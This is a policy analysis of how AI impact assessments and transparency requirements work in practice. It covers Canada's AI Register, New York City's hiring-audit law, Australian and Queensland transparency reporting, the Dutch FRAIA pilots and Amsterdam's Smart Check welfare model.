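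Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by risk level. The employment insurance, passport and spousal immigration tools discussed earlier are all at Level I or II. So is a system at Public Services and Procurement Canada, whose raw score of 54 fell to 46 after the discount for mitigation. Its mitigation score of 37 was the lowest that earned the discount in version 0.10.0, though the department may have used a different version.

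One such case is not evidence of manipulation. But if many mitigation scores across all the published forms were just above the threshold and very few were just below it, that would suggest that departments adjust their answers to reach it. With only a few dozen forms, this test would be weak, but it would get stronger as more are published.

Departments must publish only the final results of an assessment, not the early version from the design phase. If a department drops a harmful project after seeing its first score, the portal may have no record of it. Stopping such a project might be the most useful thing an assessment does, but a count of published forms won't include it.

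### Why most of the 409 registered systems may not need an assessment

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first AI Register, which lists 409 systems from 42 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and found few signs of completed impact assessments. They also cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, of which only about 12 (4%) had a publicly available government assessment.

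Dividing the 22 published assessments by the 409 registered systems, which gives about 5%, would not measure compliance even if both numbers came from the same year. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the questionnaire only for systems that make or support administrative decisions, and programs that translate documents or summarise meetings normally do neither. About 180 of the registered systems (44%) were also still in development, and a department doesn't have to publish final results until just before production. Only about 160 (39%) were in production.

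Das and colleagues found that 86.3% of the systems are for government employees, but this alone does not exempt them from the directive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in 2023 extended it to internal services. Two years before the amendments, internal reviewers had warned that the rules were too narrow, The Logic reported in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*.

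Employees also use many tools that affect the public. One is the employment insurance model, which is in the register and has a published assessment. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information. Only officers see the screen, but that does not protect a traveller whom the tool flags by mistake.

Calculating a real compliance rate would require deciding whether each system in production supports an administrative decision, then looking for its assessment. The register has columns for details such as users, status, vendor and data sources, but none for whether a system supports such a decision or has an assessment. Adding a column with either a link to the assessment or the department's reason for not needing one would provide most of the missing information.

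The register is also incomplete. The Government of Canada describes it as an early version assembled from existing sources, including the impact assessments themselves. Systems with published assessments were therefore more likely to be included, which would make the assessed share look higher than it is across all government systems. Most of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies are absent. Chinook, a widely criticized tool for processing visa applications, is also absent unless it is listed under another name.

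Das and colleagues also studied what departments wrote in their entries. Departments mostly described technical abilities and time saved, and rarely explained how staff learn to use a system or what an officer does with a flag. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify the data. The researchers call these omissions "bureaucratic silences". Their counts are easy to check, but their interpretation of the descriptions is more open to dispute because one person did the initial coding and the team did not measure agreement between coders. Departments that wrote nothing about training may still have trained their staff well.

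### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, unlike Canada's rules, binds private employers. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

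Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies by mid-September (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students examined 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These more than 370 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool meets this standard if its output is the only factor, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer that gives a score the same weight as the interview can decide that the law does not apply and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that uses no such tool or one that ignores the law.

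The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, had access that the students lacked. His auditors examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They called it "ineffective" in their December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem among 32 companies. The auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These instances are only potential because the law's coverage depends on how each employer uses its tool. Even so, the gap is too large for anyone to rely on the department's earlier reviews.

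STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department received only two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence that applicants were content, because when the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, the city routed only three of them correctly.

Even perfect enforcement would reveal little about discrimination, because the law sets no pass mark. The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish that ratio but not to change anything, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that stops using the tool after a poor result doesn't have to publish it, so the public record will tend to omit the cases in which an audit worked best.

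New York City has no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, according to a follow-up audit described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report what they use. A spokesperson responded that the March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, greater use of AI, or both.

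### Australia's transparency statements

Most Australian federal departments and agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement since February 2025. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) began searching for these statements six months after the deadline and collected 110, some of them voluntary. One member of the team read and coded them all.

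| What the statement contains | Statements out of 110 |
|---|---|
| A declaration that the body does not use AI | 14 |
| Wording too vague to show whether it uses AI | 5 |
| No mention of an accountable official having been appointed | 11 |
| An official, but no role or contact details | 7 |
| Nothing about human oversight | 14 |
| Copied or paraphrased wording about effects on the public | 19 |

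Some of the omissions are harmless. Three of the 11 bodies with no accountable official were not using AI, and only seven of the 14 statements that did not mention human oversight came from bodies that were using it.

The copied wording satisfies the rules. The government's standard told agencies to disclose uses where the public may directly interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. The Treasury replied, in almost the same words, that it had no such uses. That answer would be true if the public never encountered its AI, if the effects were minor, or if the effects were serious but subject to human review. Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame the standard for combining several questions in one. The current version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, has a separate item on whether AI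 may significantly affect the public, which should make that answer harder to give.

The compliance rate depends on which bodies the policy binds. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies it considered bound, and apparently regarded all of them as compliant. The researchers identified another 30 that might be bound but could find no statement from them. If all 30 are bound, compliance drops to about 75% (92 of 122). Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, notes that the agency considers some of the 30 out of scope, so the true rate is probably between 75% and 100%.

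The official list had its own errors. It included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, for which the researchers could find neither a statement nor a website. According to the government's directory, the agency ceased operations in 2014.

The researchers had recommended a central list linking to every statement, and the Digital Transformation Agency now provides one in *Australian Government AI transparency statements*. The list makes it easier to check whether a statement exists, but each agency remains responsible for the content of its own statement.

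The Australian Information Commissioner separately reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Public information did not show whether 17 of them (74%) did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Some may never have used the authority and so had little to disclose, but a person refused a payment has no way of knowing whether the agency automates decisions. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to privacy law will require many federal agencies to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. This is a legal duty, unlike the AI policy, which agencies can ignore without consequences.

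### Measurements that nobody has published

Better forms would not close every gap, because the people filling them in need measurements that may not be available. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) searched 186 reports that developers published when they released AI models, and 183 sources of post-release evaluations, for evidence on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions.

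The developers' own reports covered these subjects sparsely and often superficially. Reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside evaluators, including academics and non-profit organisations, covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

Outsiders can test a released model for bias by sending it questions, but such tests do not show where its training data came from, what the developer paid content moderators, or what equipment the training used. Only the developer can report these things with authority. More independent testing would therefore improve the evidence on discrimination but add little on labour or the environment.

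The study covers published evaluations, and developers may have run tests they did not publish. The reports are therefore a better guide to what customers can learn than to what developers know. A retailer that leaves a question about training emissions blank may have asked its supplier and received no answer. A box for "asked the supplier, no reply" would let a reviewer distinguish that retailer from one that never asked.

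## What organisations report about using them

Published forms don't show how much time people had to answer them or what happened afterwards. Most of what researchers know about this comes from asking the people involved, and auditors and journalists have added a few detailed cases.

### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). At the time, fairness work mostly depended on individual employees who cared about it and improvised. The practitioners hoped a checklist would make this work a normal part of development and give those employees some backing. They wanted it to start discussions, fit the way their teams already worked, and be adaptable to different products.

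They also expected people to tick the boxes on a checklist without thinking if managers simply imposed it. This concern was reasonable, because answering honestly can delay a launch.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, few people used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, researchers were finding that some data scientists and product managers had rewritten checklist items to suit their own tools and routines. Some organisations had made compliance checklists and internal audits mandatory, and some staff had performance targets that included good documentation. The practitioners of 2020 had wanted this kind of support, but they had also feared compulsory checklists tied to targets.

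Attitudes also seem to have changed. Deng and colleagues cite Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and heard that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously. This is better evidence than two separate surveys, because the change cannot come from interviewing different people. However, it only shows what practitioners perceive, and people who agree to discuss AI ethics twice are probably more interested in it than most.

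The complaints have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 report that practitioners lack expertise or training. More than 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract. These counts show that the complaints are widespread among the people researchers contacted, but they don't measure what share of companies have the problems, because a study with 12 interviews counts as much as a survey of 1,000 executives.

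Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal how a checklist fails. For example, an engineer might explain that the form arrived after the team had settled the design, which no completed form would show. But interviews cannot show how often this happens, or whether the product would have been better if the form had arrived earlier. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, and most did not focus on generative AI. All the reviewers had also written papers of the kind they were reviewing, and several work at Microsoft Research, so the review is partly an insider account.

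### Who answers, and when

The people who answer ethics questions often have little control over the schedule. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners had to fit their work into timelines and budgets set by product teams, which left time for only a superficial check. Companies usually consulted users only after finishing the main features. A few had created review boards, but these often lacked clear authority or resources. Start-ups had the most trouble finding time for ethics work.

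Better forms can solve part of the problem. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) set out to design a report that engineers, managers and compliance staff could all use. They started with requirements from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and an ISO standard. They then held individual 30-minute sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, revising the template after every three to six people. By the fifth version, participants were raising no significant new problems.

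The researchers then filled in the template for a real app that supports meetings, and showed the resulting report to eight practitioners and five compliance experts alongside a more conventional one. Participants found the new report more complete and said it covered a wider range of effects. They rated both reports as highly adaptable to other AI uses and to different roles. They also said they would use the new report to guide design as well as to show compliance before release.

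Bogucka and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the template produces a fuller document, but no evidence that this leads to a better app. Their first recruits for the design sessions had to be familiar with the AI Act and working on an AI project. A product manager who has never read the Act might find the template much harder to use.

Trials of ALTAI, the EU's own assessment list, point to a related problem, that some questions go to people who cannot answer them. The High-Level Expert Group on AI revised the list after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, then applied the finished version to a driver-assistance system still in development. Most of the list fitted, but they judged that the team could disregard some parts on human agency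 and transparency. They also concluded that a supplier alone could not address the larger questions about society and the environment. A company that makes one braking component, for example, has little influence over how many cars are on the road.

They recommended removing repetition and writing separate versions for different industries and stages of development. The trial covered one project and tested whether the questions were suitable. It did not test whether answering them made the system safer.

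### The Dutch pilots

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is a long questionnaire that officials discuss as a group. They weigh the expected benefits of an algorithm against its effects on fundamental rights, then decide whether to use it, change it or drop it. Utrecht University developed it for the Interior Ministry in 2021. In 2023 the university and a government technology team ran 15 pilots at 14 organisations, including the tax authority, the military police and several city councils. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reported the results when one pilot was still unfinished.

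The standard format took five hours, usually over two or three days, plus an hour for an introductory meeting and an evaluation. Straatman and colleagues recommend groups of four to eight, so one assessment takes 20 to 40 hours of staff time, excluding preparation and looking up missing answers. Two or three outside supervisors also attended. Five hours was ample for many cases but too short for others. Several external developers took part and found the process instructive, but said they would have to charge their clients for the time.

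Organisations found it difficult to choose participants. Sessions had between three and twenty people. In some large groups, people who knew little about the case used up time discussing what words meant, and one participant admitted they had "been told to attend" without understanding why. Some other organisations invited only the people needed to answer the questions, so nobody was there to challenge the answers.

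Participants reported that colleagues from other professions raised points they had not considered. In some pilots, the group found no effect on fundamental rights but did find ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible for the algorithm. The questionnaire covers only fundamental rights and would not necessarily have revealed these problems, so a good moderator had to let the discussion go beyond its questions.

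The groups could not settle questions about data quality or the algorithm's performance by discussion alone, because people can agree that error rates matter without knowing what they are. Straatman and colleagues note that there was often only time to discuss these questions in the abstract, and that some cases might need further investigation.

The report names no algorithm that an organisation changed or abandoned because of a pilot. Some organisations may have done so, but the report keeps individual cases anonymous, and Utrecht University did not normally see the completed forms. Large changes were unlikely anyway, because almost all the participants brought an algorithm that was already built or in use. Some participants had not decided beforehand who would receive the completed assessment or whether any decision would depend on it.

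The praise needs discounting because organisations volunteered and chose their own cases, which made very controversial algorithms less likely to be included. The people who collected the feedback had also run the sessions, and some of them came from the university that wrote the questionnaire. Their claim that sceptical participants were "always positively surprised afterwards" is hard to take at face value.

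The criticisms are more credible because they go against the university's interest. Most organisations complained that the questions overlapped with the data protection assessment they already had to do. Several could not tell when an answer was good enough. The organisers first invited only municipalities, received too few applications, and still struggled to fill the places after inviting other public bodies. All the participants wanted a quick scan to screen for algorithms that needed the full process.

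Straatman and colleagues also warn against using the questionnaire as a "checkbox". If a group finds that an algorithm affects rights disproportionately, the organisation has reason to revise or stop it, but finding nothing wrong does not mean that the organisation should go ahead.

### Queensland's missing assessments

Since September 2024, the Australian state of Queensland has required its departments to assess the ethical risks of every AI system they use. Departments can use the state's own method, the Foundational AI Risk Assessment (FAIRA), or another ethical framework. A year later, the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined two systems at the Department of Transport and Main Roads. The department had not done a full ethical assessment of either.

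One system analyses roadside photographs to find drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. It predates the policy, and the department had already done privacy assessments that partly covered discrimination and accountability. People also check the system's results at several stages.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million |
| Assessments reviewed by the contractor's staff | 2.7 million |
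| Potential offences reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 |
| Fines issued | 114,000 |

The contractor's staff passed on only about 5% of what the AI sent them. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the system sends many doubtful cases to people while its accuracy improves, so the low rate is partly deliberate. The low rate is also good evidence that the reviewers do more than approve whatever they see. The figures cannot show how many offences the AI missed, or whether reviewers had to clear innocent drivers from some groups more often than from others.

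The other system, QChat, is a chatbot for government employees. The department's security risk assessment in August 2024 recommended an AI policy, staff training and a process for handling breaches. The outside auditors found that the department had not put all of these measures in place. The department also had a dashboard that showed how staff used QChat, but did not use it for monitoring, although staff had held 72,000 conversations by June 2025.

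The auditors' own list, the Queensland Audit Office's *Checklist for managing ethical risks in artificial intelligence* (2025), has 29 questions for governing bodies. One is whether the organisation keeps a central inventory of its AI systems. The transport department would have had to answer no, so this question would have exposed the gap. Another is whether the organisation provides training or resources on ethical risks. The department could have answered yes because it had introduced a course in 2024, but few employees took it. A question about the share of users who had completed the course would have shown the low participation.

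The audit changed the departments' plans more than their AI systems. The departments agreed to the recommendations, and iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the transport department intended to start using FAIRA by the end of 2025. Some agencies had found FAIRA too complex for low-risk systems, so the department in charge of the policy promised a "lite" version. It aimed to make one version or the other compulsory in the fourth quarter of 2026. The auditors examined how the department managed risk but did not test for themselves whether the cameras or the chatbot treated people fairly.

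Findings from one department cannot show how common missing assessments are. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing—Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2* (2025), an assistant auditor-general said his office chose this department because it was already using AI and had had about 12 months to apply the policy. The state has no complete register from which to draw a random sample. But the case shows that if nobody checks, a requirement can go unmet for a year, even for a system that makes 200 million assessments annually.

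### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam completed its assessments but still had a model it could not use. The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigators to examine. Caseworkers were already making these selections, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation can delay payments, and investigators may demand bank records or visit people's homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, whose journalists obtained versions of the model and data on its results.

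*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, a security scan and the FRAIA (under its Dutch abbreviation, IAMA). The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The team left out gender and nationality and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect.

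The strongest objections came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes benefit recipients. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to remove age. But in March 2022 it called for the project to end, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection concerned whether the city should profile applicants at all, so a more accurate algorithm would not have answered it. The council could not veto the project, and the city continued.

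In 2022 the city tested the model on past applications and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, which the approvals had not revealed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
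| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants did 29% worse by that measure, and 70% worse when only applicants who did not need investigating were counted. Dutch applicants did worse in the last row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

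The team corrected the model by changing how much weight it gave to past cases from different groups during training. In a new test, most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. When the city tried the model on almost 1,600 new applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them.

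A careful answer to a question about representative data might have predicted that the model would flag too many people. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias was much harder to foresee, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The project manager accordingly said only that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

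The accounts differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would mean the city had no direct comparison between the two. Privacy law prevented the release of individual records, so Lighthouse Reports relied on the city to run its tests and return the totals.

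In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, although some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applicants, though the city's own analysis had found that they were biased too, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Ending the pilot may still have been the right decision, because the model had no clear advantage to justify the risk.

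The impact assessments may have helped by prompting the city to plan careful tests, but the public accounts do not establish this. A bad result in a live test and an official with the power to act on it led to the decision. Amsterdam is an unusually favourable case, since few cities test their existing human process for bias or share their models with journalists. The case shows that a well-funded team can complete several assessments and still build a model that fails, but it does not show how often that happens.

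The official record of Smart Check is poor. Its Algorithm Register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. The entry still contains claims from before the pilot that the model selects cases better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. It shows that the city assessed the system and stopped using it, but not that the system failed.

### Cover for managers or leverage for staff

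Critics argue that checklists protect organisations more than the public. Deng and colleagues found practitioners in many studies who feared their own assessments were turning into paperwork, mostly because they lacked time and staff. They also cite Balayn and colleagues, who watched practitioners calculate all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then pick some to justify the model. The short and empty explanations in the EMNLP checklists fit this pattern.

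Legal research suggests why the pattern can last. Deng and colleagues draw on Edelman's work on American discrimination law. When a law is vague, companies set up procedures and courts accept them as evidence of diligence, but the treatment of employees may not change. Waldman later found something similar in privacy law. An AI impact assessment could easily serve the same purpose, and Canadian officials openly named limiting liability as a benefit of theirs.

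One argument for required forms is that they give employees a requirement to cite when they raise concerns. A manager can easily ignore a junior engineer who feels uneasy about an AI agent that handles refunds. But if the form requires an error rate for each customer group and that box is empty, the manager has to pay for the test or sign an incomplete form. In several of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners used existing or expected regulation in this way to persuade their employers to spend money on responsible AI.

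Formal requirements also help outsiders. The Queensland auditors could show that the transport department had fallen short because the policy specified what it should have done. In Amsterdam, the team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct its bias. The fairness standard therefore limited the influence of enthusiasm for the project.

Most of the evidence that these forms become box-ticking, or that they give staff leverage, comes from people describing their own workplaces. Practitioners may blame the form for their employer's lack of interest, and those who won an argument may give it too much credit. Box-ticking is better documented, because researchers have recorded it across many companies over several years. The examples of leverage mostly involve winning budgets, and seldom stopping a product.

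A form gives staff leverage when someone outside the project reads the answers and has the authority to delay or stop the work. The same form protects managers if it is filed away and read only when somebody sues. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam city councillor, learned about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as when profiling is justified. An earlier vote by the city council could have settled whether the city wanted a model before it spent the money, though it would not have made the model more accurate.

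An organisation can find out whether its forms have any effect by recording what happens afterwards. Suppose a company completes 40 assessments in a year, and they recommend 60 safeguards. If six months later it has put 50 in place and delayed two launches, the forms are probably having some effect. If it has put five in place and changed no launch dates, staff who call the process a box-ticking exercise are probably right.
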